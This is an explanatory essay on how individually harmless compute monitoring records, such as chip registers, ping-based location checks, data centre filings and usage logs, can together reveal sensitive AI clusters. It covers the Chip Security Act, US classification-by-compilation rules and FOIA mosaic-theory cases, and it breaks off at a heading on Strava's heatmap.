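# The mosaic effect in compute monitoring data: when chip locations and usage records become sensitive

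## What the mosaic effect is and what compute monitoring records contain

The mosaic effect occurs when pieces of information that are harmless individually can reveal something sensitive together. US secrecy rules let officials classify a collection of unclassified facts for this reason. The effect matters for AI policy because lawmakers and researchers want to track compute, the processing power used for AI, and tracking it requires records of where AI chips are and how people use them.

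In an invented example, a freight company logs the delivery of 2,500 AI servers to a warehouse. The local electricity company publishes a notice of a new 30-megawatt connection at the same address. The property register lists the warehouse's tenant as a holding company with no website, which shares its registered office with an AI developer. Each record looks ordinary on its own, because freight companies deliver servers every week, a 30-megawatt connection could serve a factory, and holding companies often rent warehouses. Together, the records reveal that the developer is secretly building a cluster of about 20,000 AI chips (a server of this kind usually holds eight), and the date on the electricity notice shows roughly when it will switch on.

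### Compiling and summing

People who write about the mosaic effect often call combining records "aggregation", which is confusing because the word has two nearly opposite meanings. Security officials who worry about aggregation mean compiling, which is gathering many separate records in one place with their detail intact. When privacy officers recommend aggregation, they mean summing, which is replacing many records with a total, an average or a map of totals so that individual records disappear.

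Suppose three data centres report to a regulator that they have 5,000, 20,000 and 75,000 chips. Compiling the reports gives a list, and anyone who steals it learns which data centre matters most. Summing them gives a total of 100,000, and nobody can work out the individual counts from that number alone. An instruction to "aggregate the data before sharing it" could therefore produce either the list that the security official fears or the total that the privacy officer wants. Summed data can still reveal sensitive sites. The exercise app Strava's anonymised map of users' routes, for example, showed the outlines of military bases.

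The mosaic effect works through four mechanisms:

- Summing: a total hides each person or chip inside it but can still expose the group that produced it.
- Counting: a partial list, even a handful of serial numbers, can reveal how many items exist in all.
- Linking: two records that share a field, such as an address, join into one that shows an owner or a purpose.
- Timing: repeated records of the same cluster show, through their rhythm and their changes, what its operator is doing.

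The warehouse case is mostly linking, with the address as the shared field.

### Chips, clusters and the H100-equivalent

An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, which consists largely of multiplying large tables of numbers. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. A single chip is far too slow to train a leading model, so developers network thousands of them into a cluster that works on one job. The size of the cluster limits how much training its owner can do in a given time, which is why a rival would want to know it.

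A plain count of chips can mislead, because models differ a good deal in speed. Analysts get round this with the H100-equivalent, a unit that expresses any quantity of AI chips as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing capacity. For a site with several models of chip, the sum is

H100-equivalents = Σ (number of chips of model *i*) × (speed of model *i* ÷ speed of an H100).

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, a common number format in AI training. Nvidia's older A100 performs about 312 trillion, or 0.32 H100-equivalents, and the newer B200 about 2,250 trillion, or 2.3 H100-equivalents. A site with 10,000 A100s and 10,000 B200s therefore has 20,000 chips but about 26,000 H100-equivalents. These ratios vary somewhat with the number format and ignore memory and networking. Like summing, the conversion hides some detail, because a reader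 who sees only "26,000" can't tell which chip models the site has.

### Five questions and five kinds of record

A set of compute records is sensitive if a rival could gain strategic intelligence from it, meaning knowledge of a state's or company's capability, vulnerabilities or plans. For compute, this intelligence covers how much there is, where it is, whose it is, what it is for, and when it will be ready or its work will be done.

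In the warehouse case, the delivery log shows how much hardware arrived, the address shows where it is, the tenant's registered office shows whose it is, and the electricity notice gives a fair idea of when it will be running. The three documents don't show what the cluster is for. The developer might train a new model on it or use it to serve existing customers, and a rival would need usage records to tell which.

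Compute monitoring, as its proponents describe it, would draw on roughly five kinds of record.

| Record | Typical fields | Who holds such data today | Questions it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register entry | Serial number, model, owner, site | Chip designers, server makers, distributors and resellers, each for its own sales; the US Commerce Department for licensed exports | How much, where, whose |
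| Location check | Chip identifier, date, inspector's count or signal delay, estimated position | Nvidia, for GPUs that run its monitoring software; the Commerce Department, for its own checks abroad | Where |
| Data centre filing | Power capacity, connection date, cooling equipment, backup generators | Electricity companies, planning offices and environmental regulators, often in public files | How much, where, by when |
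| Cloud customer record | Name, country, payment details, identity checks | Cloud companies | Whose |
| Usage record | Account, number of chips, start and end times, load | Cloud companies and cluster operators | For what, by when |

Nobody has a complete chip register. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the initial export. This is largely because of how companies sell chips. Designers often don't sell to the final user, as the researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, and a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller on the way. Each company keeps its own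 piece of the record, which helps smugglers but also means that a spy who wants the whole record has to break into many companies.

Nvidia has the closest thing to a live register. On November 30, 2026, the company announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud providers whose main business is renting out GPUs, must use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc 2026) reports that these providers will have to use the tool to prove where their GPUs are, and that a new compliance chief will report to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and to its board. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the company was already requiring firms in that region to join its monitoring programme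 to get official partner status.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs. It uses server telemetry and signal travel times, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Telemetry is data that machines send about their own state, which for GPUs commonly includes load, temperature and power draw. A system with both inputs may therefore hold location checks alongside something close to usage records, with the same chip identifiers on both. This data matters to the customers who rent the GPUs as well as to the clouds that own them, and Seyfferth (2026), in *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten*, advises tenants on what to clarify about the data the service collects.

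The US government has collected some location records itself. Reuters reported in 2025 that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in shipments they considered at high risk of diversion to China. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) criticised the tactic. The resulting records cover only those targeted shipments, so they are far from a full register of chip locations.

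### Checking where a chip is

Researchers have studied location checks more closely than the other four record types. Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen assessed them in *Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They start from the problem of large-scale smuggling. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Feldgoise stresses how uncertain such figures are, since they extrapolate from the schemes that investigators happened to catch.

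CSET's researchers judged physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Geolocation can rely on GPS satellites, the networks a chip connects to, or the timing of signals ("pings") between the chip and trusted servers. Only physical inspections and ping timing met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

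The researchers compared the two remaining methods, ping timing and physical inspections, by simulating how many diverted chips each would catch per dollar in more than 10 million scenarios. Inspections did not catch more per dollar than ping timing in any of them. These results come from a model, and Feldgoise acknowledges that ping timing has serious limitations and that nobody can know how much smuggling the checks would deter. CSET recommends that BIS at first accept any method that meets the four criteria, with inspections supplementing ping timing, especially for following up suspicious cases.

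Ping timing works because no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted server, or "landmark", at a known place sends a message to the chip, and the chip returns a reply that only it can produce. If the round trip takes time *t* and signals travel at speed *v*, the chip can't be farther away than *v* × *t* ÷ 2. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a four-millisecond round trip along fibre puts the chip within 400 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer unless another machine can answer in its place. Checks from several servers narrow the area further.

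Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that verifying location by round-trip time does not reveal a chip's exact location. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Twenty miles corresponds to about a third of a millisecond of round-trip time, so even that accuracy requires very small measurement errors. It is enough to detect that a chip that should be in Malaysia is in Shenzhen, but of little help in finding a particular data centre.

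An inspection records a precise address, a date and perhaps a list of serial numbers from the racks, while a ping check need record only an identifier and a rough region. CSET prefers ping timing because it costs less per smuggled chip found. That cost comparison doesn't account for the difference in what the records contain, which matters for the mosaic effect.

A location record alone can't show a regulator that a chip is in the wrong place, because the regulator also has to know where the chip should be. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), finds that timing methods are fairly cheap and can work in software alone. It recommends combining them with other mechanisms, such as a centralised chip registry. An investigator can then compare the approved site in the registry with the chip's actual region from the ping, and treat a mismatch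 as a lead.

*Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published in Tech Policy Press, doubts the value of location tracking because a GPU in a Singapore server has the same coordinates whether it runs cloud services for an American company or belongs to a training cluster under an intermediary with ties to China. A regulator could instead take this example as a reason to ask for customer and usage records. There are signs that regulation is moving in that direction. The Commerce Department has new rules on remote access to GPU servers, which Martin reports Nvidia will implement worldwide, and controls on remote access depend on knowing who is using the servers. Enforcement therefore creates pressure to combine records, which is how the mosaic effect arises.

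### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The most important pending law on chip location is the US Chip Security Act. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it on May 15, 2025 with seven co-sponsors from both parties (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress reliably passes. In July, it was set to go into the Senate's version with two other chip bills, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). By late August, all three were included, according to *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026).

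Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on December 3, 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites a Politico report. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the only approval still missing and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defense bill. As of December 4, the final text had not been released but could be within days.

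The details may therefore change. In June, Huizenga offered an earlier draft to the House's defence bill as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It would give the Secretary of Commerce one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data centre AI chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern. On-site audits, ping checks, and periodic attestations from an American-run or otherwise trusted company that all its chips are accounted for would qualify, as would other methods the Secretary finds convincing.

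The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says people at Nvidia told him privately that the company could do it. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But Nvidia announced its own location requirement less than three weeks later, which makes the infeasibility claim hard to sustain, at least for a 20-mile check. The one-year deadline is also consistent with Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, which lists measures that regulators could all have in place in about a year.

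The part of the draft most relevant to the mosaic effect is a short clause on enforcement powers. Under it, the Secretary "may" maintain a record of the chips, with the location and current end-user of each, and may require anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or exporting them to supply the information. Because these powers are optional, the Commerce Department could leave the data with the companies and ask for reports only when a check fails, or it could compile a register of every advanced American AI chip abroad. The committee's text had required reports of failed checks, but the June draft made even those optional.

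The draft bars the department from applying any of its requirements to chips inside the United States, so a thief who copied the register would learn how American chips are spread among foreign buyers, possibly including allied governments, but nothing directly about domestic clusters. The listed fields cover how many chips there are, where they are and whose they are, but not their load or running times. Where the "end-user" is a cloud company, they may also leave out its customers. The draft carries over a confidentiality provision from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which generally keeps information that companies give the department out of public release, including in response to journalists' records requests, but doesn't protect it from an intelligence service that gets into the database.

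The public argument over the bill has mostly been about dangers other than record-keeping. Nvidia has objected to backdoors, kill switches and spyware, and CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that nothing in the bill can be read as requiring a kill switch. The advocates seem to be right about the wording, but a chip with no backdoor still has an entry in a register. The CAIS Action Fund also argues that ping checks protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. That is a reasonable description of the ping itself, but it doesn't address the separate power to keep a record of locations and end-users.

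Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March text makes the record optional. Rehman argues that it should be required because it would help current enforcement and could later help verify a treaty.

### Registers for a treaty

The treaty proposals would require more than the Act does. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposes that authorities track chips through the supply chain so that no one could secretly build up an untracked stock. A draft agreement that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2025 would require countries to move their clusters above a certain size into declared, monitored facilities. Such a register would have to include domestic chips, which Huizenga's draft leaves out, because a treaty that ignored each country's own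 clusters would verify very little.

It would also have different readers. The Commerce Department would try to keep its record from rival states, but a treaty would entitle those states, or an inspectorate they help to run, to some of the data. Negotiators would have to agree beforehand which of the five questions their governments are willing to answer, and in how much detail.

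## When US rules let a compilation of unclassified facts be classified

If the US Commerce Department compiled a register of American AI chips abroad, it might be able to make the whole register secret while leaving each entry unclassified. The power to do this comes from Executive Order 13526, Obama's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), which sets the rules federal agencies follow in deciding what to keep secret. Section 1.7(e) of the order deals with classification by compilation. It lets officials classify a collection of individually unclassified items if the collection reveals an "additional association or relationship" that:

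1. meets the order's ordinary standards for classification, and
2. is not otherwise revealed in the individual items.

The order was still in force in August 2026. That month, the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises government secrecy, described it in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) as the source of the classification rules. The compilation clause is older than Obama's order. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the same wording from the earlier Executive Order 13292.

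### What the test requires

A compilation can be classified only if it reveals something that no single item does. The order doesn't define "association or relationship", but the link between the AI developer and the chips in the invented warehouse case is a fair example. Copying the delivery logs of three well-known data centres into one file would save a reader some time but reveal nothing that wasn't already in the logs.

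The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) sets the same threshold. Under this manual, officials should avoid classifying data merely because a lot of it is in one place. The combined data has to reveal something that the separate pieces don't.

Totals are a harder case. Suppose 200 delivery records each give a number of chips. No record contains the total, but anyone holding all 200 can add up the numbers. It is debatable whether the total is a "relationship" between the records or just the records themselves, read together. The manual's wording seems to cover totals, since a reader who has seen only one record would not know the total.

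The new fact that a compilation reveals must also meet the standards that apply to any secret. It must belong to one of eight subject categories, two of which could plausibly cover compute: "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of installations and infrastructure. An official must also conclude that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and be able to identify or describe the damage. The expected damage determines the level, which is Confidential for "damage", Secret for "serious damage" and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage".

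Obama's order forbids officials to classify information in order to restrain competition, prevent embarrassment or conceal violations of the law. A chip register would contain much that companies want to hide from each other, such as which cloud provider has bought the most new hardware. Commercial harm from disclosing such facts wouldn't justify classifying them unless they also bore on national security. If officials have significant doubt about whether to classify something, the order requires them to leave it unclassified.

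### Who decides, and how the marking works

Only an official with "original classification authority" can classify information for the first time. The president, the vice president and designated agency heads hold this authority, and they can delegate it in writing to named positions. At the Commerce Department, the decision to classify a chip register would fall to the Secretary or someone with delegated authority, not to the analyst who built it.

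Analysts still do much of the day-to-day classification. Under the implementing rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classified National Security Information* (2010), an employee who finds a combination that existing guidance covers applies that guidance, which is called derivative classification. If the combination reveals something the guidance didn't anticipate, the employee must refer it to an official with original classification authority. The Defense Department therefore expects its officials to write compilation decisions into their classification guides, specifically enough that users know what is classified, at what level and for how long. A guide for chip records could, for example, leave the chip count of any one site unclassified but classify a list of counts and end-users for a whole country as Secret.

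Each line of such a list would carry a "(U)" for unclassified, while the top and bottom of the page would carry the marking "Secret". The regulations allow this if the compiler attaches clear instructions about when the portions together are classified and when they aren't. A customs officer without a security clearance could then receive the line about a single crate of chips.

Registers are usually databases, though, which have no fixed pages to mark. If a system can determine the correct marking for each query result, it should display it. Otherwise, the default under the Code of Federal Regulations is to mark every result with the highest classification in the database and warn that some of the content may be classified at a lower level or unclassified. A chip register without a good marking mechanism could therefore label the answer to a question about a single chip "Secret". This would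 complicate enforcement, because the people who inspect shipments and data centres often lack clearances, and some work for foreign governments.

A user can get around even a good mechanism by requesting unclassified entries one at a time and assembling the classified list elsewhere. To prevent this, the system would have to track what each user has seen, and even then users could pool their results.

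### Records that vendors hold

Obama's order applies only to information that the US government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. The order defines control as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to the information. The order doesn't cover most chip records, because companies create them for their own purposes. The table compares a register that Commerce Department staff compile with the same facts in a vendor's own database.

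| Condition for classifying | Register compiled by the Commerce Department | Same facts in a vendor's database |
|---|---|---|
| An official with authority decides | The Secretary or a delegate could | The company has no such official |
| The government owns, produced or controls the information | Yes, its staff produced the register | Generally no, unless the company compiles it for the government |
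| The subject is on the order's list | Arguably | Arguably |
| An official can describe the damage from disclosure | Depends on what the compilation reveals | Depends on what the compilation reveals |

The order gives officials no general power to classify the data in Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence system, however revealing it is. If Nvidia sent a copy to the Commerce Department, the department might classify the register it built from that copy. But the original would stay on Nvidia's servers under whatever protection the company chose, so a spy would naturally target it instead.

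By contrast, a register that a contractor builds for the government counts as "produced for" it. The order also covers contractors, licensees and grantees who create something they believe needs classifying. They must protect the material and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. The order's reach is less clear if Congress merely requires vendors to keep location records and answer questions about them. Such records would probably stay outside the order unless the government also controlled who could see them.

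Nuclear weapons data is an exception because the Atomic Energy Act's category for it, Restricted Data, doesn't explicitly require government control. AI chips don't fall under that act, so protecting a vendor's records would take another kind of law, such as security requirements for companies that hold them.

Outside analysts have even more freedom. The order doesn't cover a researcher's compilation of satellite photographs and planning files, because the researcher isn't working for the government. Espionage law is also limited. In *United States v. Dedeyan* (1978), an appeals court approved jury instructions under which information does not relate to the national defence if anyone can lawfully find it and the government has made no effort to guard it.

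### The dispute inside the government

Officials have disagreed since the 1950s about whether unclassified items can make a classified whole. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the US nuclear programme, told a contractor to give files of Secret documents Top Secret protection if someone could combine the documents to calculate Top Secret information. But by 1958 the AEC's monthly classification bulletin stated, "A compilation of unclassified information is unclassified." It added that if a subject as a whole was secret, some of the data that made it up had to be secret too.

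*Classification of Compilations of Information* (Quist, 1991) gives the fullest defence of the 1958 rule. Arvin Quist, a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear site in Tennessee, considered the 1950 letter an example of improper classification. His rule covers compilations to which the compiler adds no expert knowledge, such as a township map that a clerk could draw from public land records. An expert who selects the reliable figures or adds comments has contributed new information, which officials can classify in the usual way.

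Quist bases the rule on the "keystone principle" of the Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's weapons work. If a secret photograph were cut into jigsaw pieces and officials released every piece, anyone could reassemble it, so officials have to hold back at least one. When a compilation reveals a secret, Quist concludes that somebody made a mistake earlier by leaving all the pieces unclassified. The remedy is to classify the key piece.

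He adds that an adversary can compile the same items, so classifying the government's copy costs money without keeping the information secret, and makes the whole system look silly. The Coolidge Committee, made up of a former assistant secretary of defense and four retired senior officers, had already taken a similar view in 1956, when it cited compilations of unclassified data as an example of the Defense Department's "attempt to do the impossible".

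The department kept the practice anyway. Its 1982 regulation said compilations should normally stay unclassified, but allowed exceptions "in unusual circumstances" where the combination provides an "added factor" that warrants classification. Quist's later chapter, also titled *Classification of Compilations of Information*, suggests that the department may have taken this position because it marked documents paragraph by paragraph. A classifier who judges each paragraph in isolation can miss what the paragraphs reveal together, and then needs a compilation rule to correct the error.

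#### Can the adversary compile it too?

Quist's point about adversaries is convincing when the items are public. If planning notices on six council websites reveal a cluster, classifying an official's list of those notices as Secret does very little to hide the cluster.

But unclassified information can still be private. A distributor's sales ledger and a cloud company's customer file are both unclassified, yet a foreign intelligence service would have to steal them. When different companies hold the pieces, an official compilation lets the service get them all in one theft instead of many. Quist considers an exception for compilations that take substantial effort, and finds a possible yardstick in the Manhattan Project, where officials used 15 person-years of work as a guideline in declassification decisions. He rejects the exception because compiling takes labour but no expertise, and because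 copyright and trade secret law mostly don't protect labour alone. This seems like the wrong comparison, because an intelligence service has a limited number of analysts, so the time a compilation takes matters even if the work requires no expertise.

AI is reducing the time it takes to compile facts. The Department of Defense manual now includes, among its questions for classifiers, whether a capability is "susceptible to data aggregation from artificial intelligence". Faster compiling strengthens Quist's argument for public records, because an adversary will soon have the list anyway, but not for records that an adversary still has to steal.

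#### Do harms of zero add up to zero?

Quist also offers an arithmetical argument. If releasing a Confidential item causes damage of 1 on an arbitrary scale, releasing an unclassified item scores 0, because by definition it causes no damage. The total damage from a compilation of unclassified items is then a sum of zeros, which is 0 however many items it contains.

This assumes that the damage from a set of items equals the sum of the damages from each item, and it is easy to construct a case where that fails. Let the secret be a single digit *s*. Choose another digit *r* at random, and write *r* on one card and the last digit of (10 + *s* − *r*) on another. If *s* is 7 and *r* is 4, the cards read 4 and 3. Someone who finds only one card learns nothing at all, since each of the ten possible secrets remains exactly as likely as before. Someone with both cards adds them, keeps the last digit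 and has the secret. Each card alone does zero damage, and the pair does all of it. For two items *a* and *b*, the correct formula is

damage(*a* and *b*) = damage(*a*) + damage(*b*) + interaction(*a*, *b*),

and the mosaic effect is the interaction term.

When Quist discusses items that are already classified, he effectively accepts that damages don't simply add. He counts the damage from releasing a Secret item as 100 times that from releasing a Confidential one, so 100 different Confidential items could together deserve a Secret marking. But he excludes a list of 100 Confidential codes that all open the same computer system, because releasing all of them would do little more damage than releasing one. If the combined damage can be less than the sum of the individual damages, there is no obvious reason why it can't also be more.

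The zeros are also doubtful, because officials leave an item unclassified when they expect too little damage to matter, even if they expect some. If each of 200 delivery records causes damage of 0.01, together they cause damage of 2, which is more than a Confidential item causes. Quist comes close to saying this in a caveat about officials who weigh the risks of release against its benefits. The risks of releasing many items may add up while the benefits overlap, so that each release looks worthwhile but releasing the whole set does not.

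The keystone principle still holds even though the arithmetic fails. Quist could answer that an official should have classified one of the two cards, which is easy with only two. This works much less well for chip records, because thousands of delivery records look alike and none is obviously the key piece. Officials would have to classify a large share of them, as an AEC bulletin of 1959 proposed for shipping records. Many of the records also belong to companies, and officials can't classify those. For compute, the government may be able to classify only its own compilation.

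#### What the "added factor" could be

The Defense Department's reply is weak because it is vague. If officials may classify a list because of an unnamed factor, they can classify nearly any list. Navy instructions of July 2008 told classifiers to consider compilation because of the volume of data on Navy networks. Reporting on those instructions, the Federation of American Scientists warned that the policy lends itself to misuse and argued that classification by compilation involves even more subjective judgement than ordinary classification.

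The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, another successor of the AEC, has been more specific. It normally treats compilations of unclassified information as unclassified, but notes that compiling can show that the information is complete for its purpose and that it represents an official evaluation. Both would apply to a chip register. An outside analyst who finds 60 clusters in a country doesn't know how many others exist, but someone who steals an official list of the same 60 knows there are no more to find. This answers Quist's point about the adversary, who may compile the same 60 entries without knowing that the list is complete. The Commission's position leaves open how complete a list has to be, which classifiers have debated in the case of missile silos.

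I find Quist's argument more convincing for public items, but agree with the Defense Department about items that different holders keep apart. The wording of section 1.7(e) is a reasonable compromise because officials must identify a new relationship and can't just cite an unspecified factor.

### Three lists in court

Most of the court cases arise under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the 1966 law that lets anyone request records from federal agencies. Its first exemption lets agencies withhold properly classified information. Courts have mostly sided with agencies on compilations, although the agencies' reasoning has not always been strong.

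*Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982) began when a newspaper reporter asked for readiness ratings, four for each of the Army's 168 major combat units. Under the Army's own regulation, the ratings for a single unit were unclassified. The Army still refused, arguing that the regulation was meant to cover the raw data, not the ratings, and that the full set was a classified compilation. A district court ordered the ratings released, pointing out that different people could request them one unit at a time and get the same list. The Army replied in an affidavit that it would have noticed such an attempt "at a very early stage" and stopped supplying the ratings.

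The appeals court reversed the decision. It accepted sworn statements from generals that the Army had always treated the information as classified and that the combination was more sensitive than its parts. Quist finds the second point unconvincing. The generals said a reader could work out the Army's combat potential from the list. Quist replies that the individual ratings show this when read together, so the compiler added nothing.

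The district court's point about one-by-one requests is still a serious problem for classification by compilation. If the Army would have released the first rating but refused the hundredth, a rating's status depended on how many others had already been released, not on what was in it. The Army evidently saw this problem, because right after first refusing the request it changed its regulation to make even a single unit's ratings Confidential, in line with the 1958 rule. Under the present order, an agency can still classify previously undisclosed information after someone has requested it, but only document by document and with the personal involvement or under the direction of a senior official.

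In *Halperin v. National Security Council* (1978), the court let the council withhold an entire list of document titles, although only some of them were classified. Morton Halperin, a former council staff member, had asked for the number and exact titles of the study and decision memoranda it had issued since Richard Nixon took office on January 20, 1969. When the council refused, he asked for the unclassified titles alone, and it refused again. Its staff secretary swore that the unclassified titles "in their totality" would show a foreign analyst which issues gravely concerned the United States and how the government reacted to world events.

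The order of the titles may have decided the case. The list was chronological and included dates, so an analyst could have compared it with a calendar of world crises. The court expressly left Halperin free to request any existing or future list of the unclassified titles in "scrambled" sequence. Quist counts the dates as information the compiler added, so he finds the result consistent with his rule. But a clerk can sort memoranda by date, and his own examples of compilations with nothing added include an alphabetized directory. The case looks more like an exception to his rule than an application of it. It also suggests a remedy for chip records, since deleting dates or shuffling entries can remove the sensitive relationship and leave much of the list usable.

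The third dispute was about bulletins that listed the Defense Department's technical reports. Some of the reports were classified, but their titles were not. The department issued the title indexes as unclassified for years, then started classifying them because, it said, the titles together revealed trends in military research. In *Florence v. Department of Defense* (1976), a district court ordered the department to release all the unclassified entries. That covered every title, so the department released the whole document.

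A Quaker peace organisation brought another case over the same series, *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense*. In 1987 an appeals court accepted that unclassified entries could form a classified compilation, but sent the case back for findings of fact, including whether a significant number of the entries also appeared in a government catalogue held by public libraries. By then, the department had replaced the bulletins with a publication that left out some of the information. The organisation asked for the old bulletins with the same details removed, and the district court refused.

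A good question to ask of any compilation is whether most of its entries are already on a library shelf. If they are, an adversary would learn little from a secret list of them.

### The mosaic theory

Classification by compilation applies to a collection of facts and leaves the individual facts unclassified. In contrast, under what lawyers call the mosaic theory, an agency may withhold a single harmless-looking fact because somebody might combine it with others.

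The theory originated outside freedom-of-information law. Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer, wanted to publish writings about the agency, and the government sued to enforce his secrecy agreement. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), a federal appeals court ruled that he had to submit the writings for review before publishing them. As a practical reason for judges to stay out of classification decisions, the court said that the importance of one item often depends on knowledge of many others, so "what may seem trivial to the uninformed" may matter greatly to someone with a broad view.

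The mosaic metaphor appeared in *Halkin v. Helms* (1978). Opponents of the Vietnam War had sued over government surveillance, and the National Security Agency refused to confirm whether it had intercepted their messages. The court upheld the refusal under the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep sensitive evidence out of a trial. The court described modern intelligence gathering as "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger work.

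Judges then applied the idea in FOIA cases. Halperin returned to court to ask for the names and fees of private lawyers who had worked for the CIA. He lost in *Halperin v. CIA* (1980), partly because such details, like jigsaw pieces, could help someone trace covert activities. The Supreme Court endorsed the reasoning five years later in *CIA v. Sims*. The requesters wanted the names of researchers and institutions behind MKULTRA, a CIA programme from the 1950s and 1960s that included experiments on mind control. The Court held that the CIA could withhold the researchers' names as intelligence sources. It could also withhold the institutions' names, because a knowledgeable observer might use them to deduce which researchers had done the work.

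*Sims* was decided under FOIA's third exemption, which covers information that another law protects, rather than on the basis of classification. The confidentiality provision in the June 2026 draft of the Chip Security Act would work the same way. The government could therefore withhold a chip register from reporters without having to show that the register passes the test in section 1.7(e).

Agencies used the theory more aggressively after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Justice Department refused to name hundreds of people it had detained in its investigation, arguing that a full list would show terrorist groups how the investigation was proceeding. The appeals court in Washington accepted this argument 2–1 in *Center for National Security Studies v. Department of Justice* (2003). A year earlier, in *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft*, another appeals court had been less willing to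 accept the same reasoning as grounds for closing deportation hearings, because it worried that the government could use it to close almost any hearing.

### Whether anyone can check a mosaic claim

In a 2005 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, David Pozen accepts that the mosaic effect is real but objects to how agencies invoke it. An agency can claim that a fact is dangerous in combination without identifying the other facts or the people who would combine them, so no evidence could count against the claim. If the fact looks trivial, the agency can answer that mosaics consist of trivial facts. Pozen also sees a conflict with FOIA, which directs judges to decide afresh whether an agency may withhold a record, and he argues for closer scrutiny. Jameel Jaffer, a civil liberties lawyer, made a similar complaint about unfalsifiable claims in the journal *Social Research* in 2010.

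One argument for courts deferring to an intelligence agency is that the agency may know which pieces of information an adversary already holds, and a judge usually doesn't. Asking the agency to explain the danger in public may also reveal what it is trying to protect, because stating that "this shipping date would confirm the location of site X" confirms the location. Publishing a record is also irreversible, whereas a court can still order the release of a wrongly withheld one later.

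These are good reasons for judges to examine some explanations in private, but not to accept an explanation that doesn't identify an inference. An agency can nearly always tell a judge in private what the secret is, which pieces lead to it and which of those pieces aren't yet public. Section 1.7(e) already requires much of this, since the official has to identify a relationship that the individual items don't reveal. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the official doesn't have to write down the expected damage when classifying the compilation, but must be able to do so if someone challenges the decision.

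Challenges are slow, however. The government's appeals panel for classification disputes had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026, according to ISOO. More than half had reached the panel because an agency missed its deadline.

An agency could also test a mosaic claim by giving the unclassified pieces to analysts who don't know the secret and seeing whether they find it and how long they take. The FBI has run a test known as Operation Mosaic, and *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2019) dealt with the records of it. But that case was about access to the records, so it can't settle whether mosaic claims are sound in general.

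Chip records suit such an experiment unusually well because the keeper of a chip register knows each cluster's true size, site and owner, and can check the analysts' answers against them. In an ordinary intelligence case, even the agency may not know what an adversary could infer. If a team with a sample of the entries and an internet connection can't name the owner of a hidden cluster, the case for classifying that sample is weak. If the team can do so in an afternoon, officials can describe the kind of relationship that the order requires.

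## Summing: why an anonymised total can expose the group behind it

Adding records together protects the people in them when many unrelated people contribute and no single group dominates. Strava's exercise map exposed military bases because soldiers supplied nearly all the records for some places, so the totals there described the soldiers even though the map named no one.

### How Strava built the heatmap

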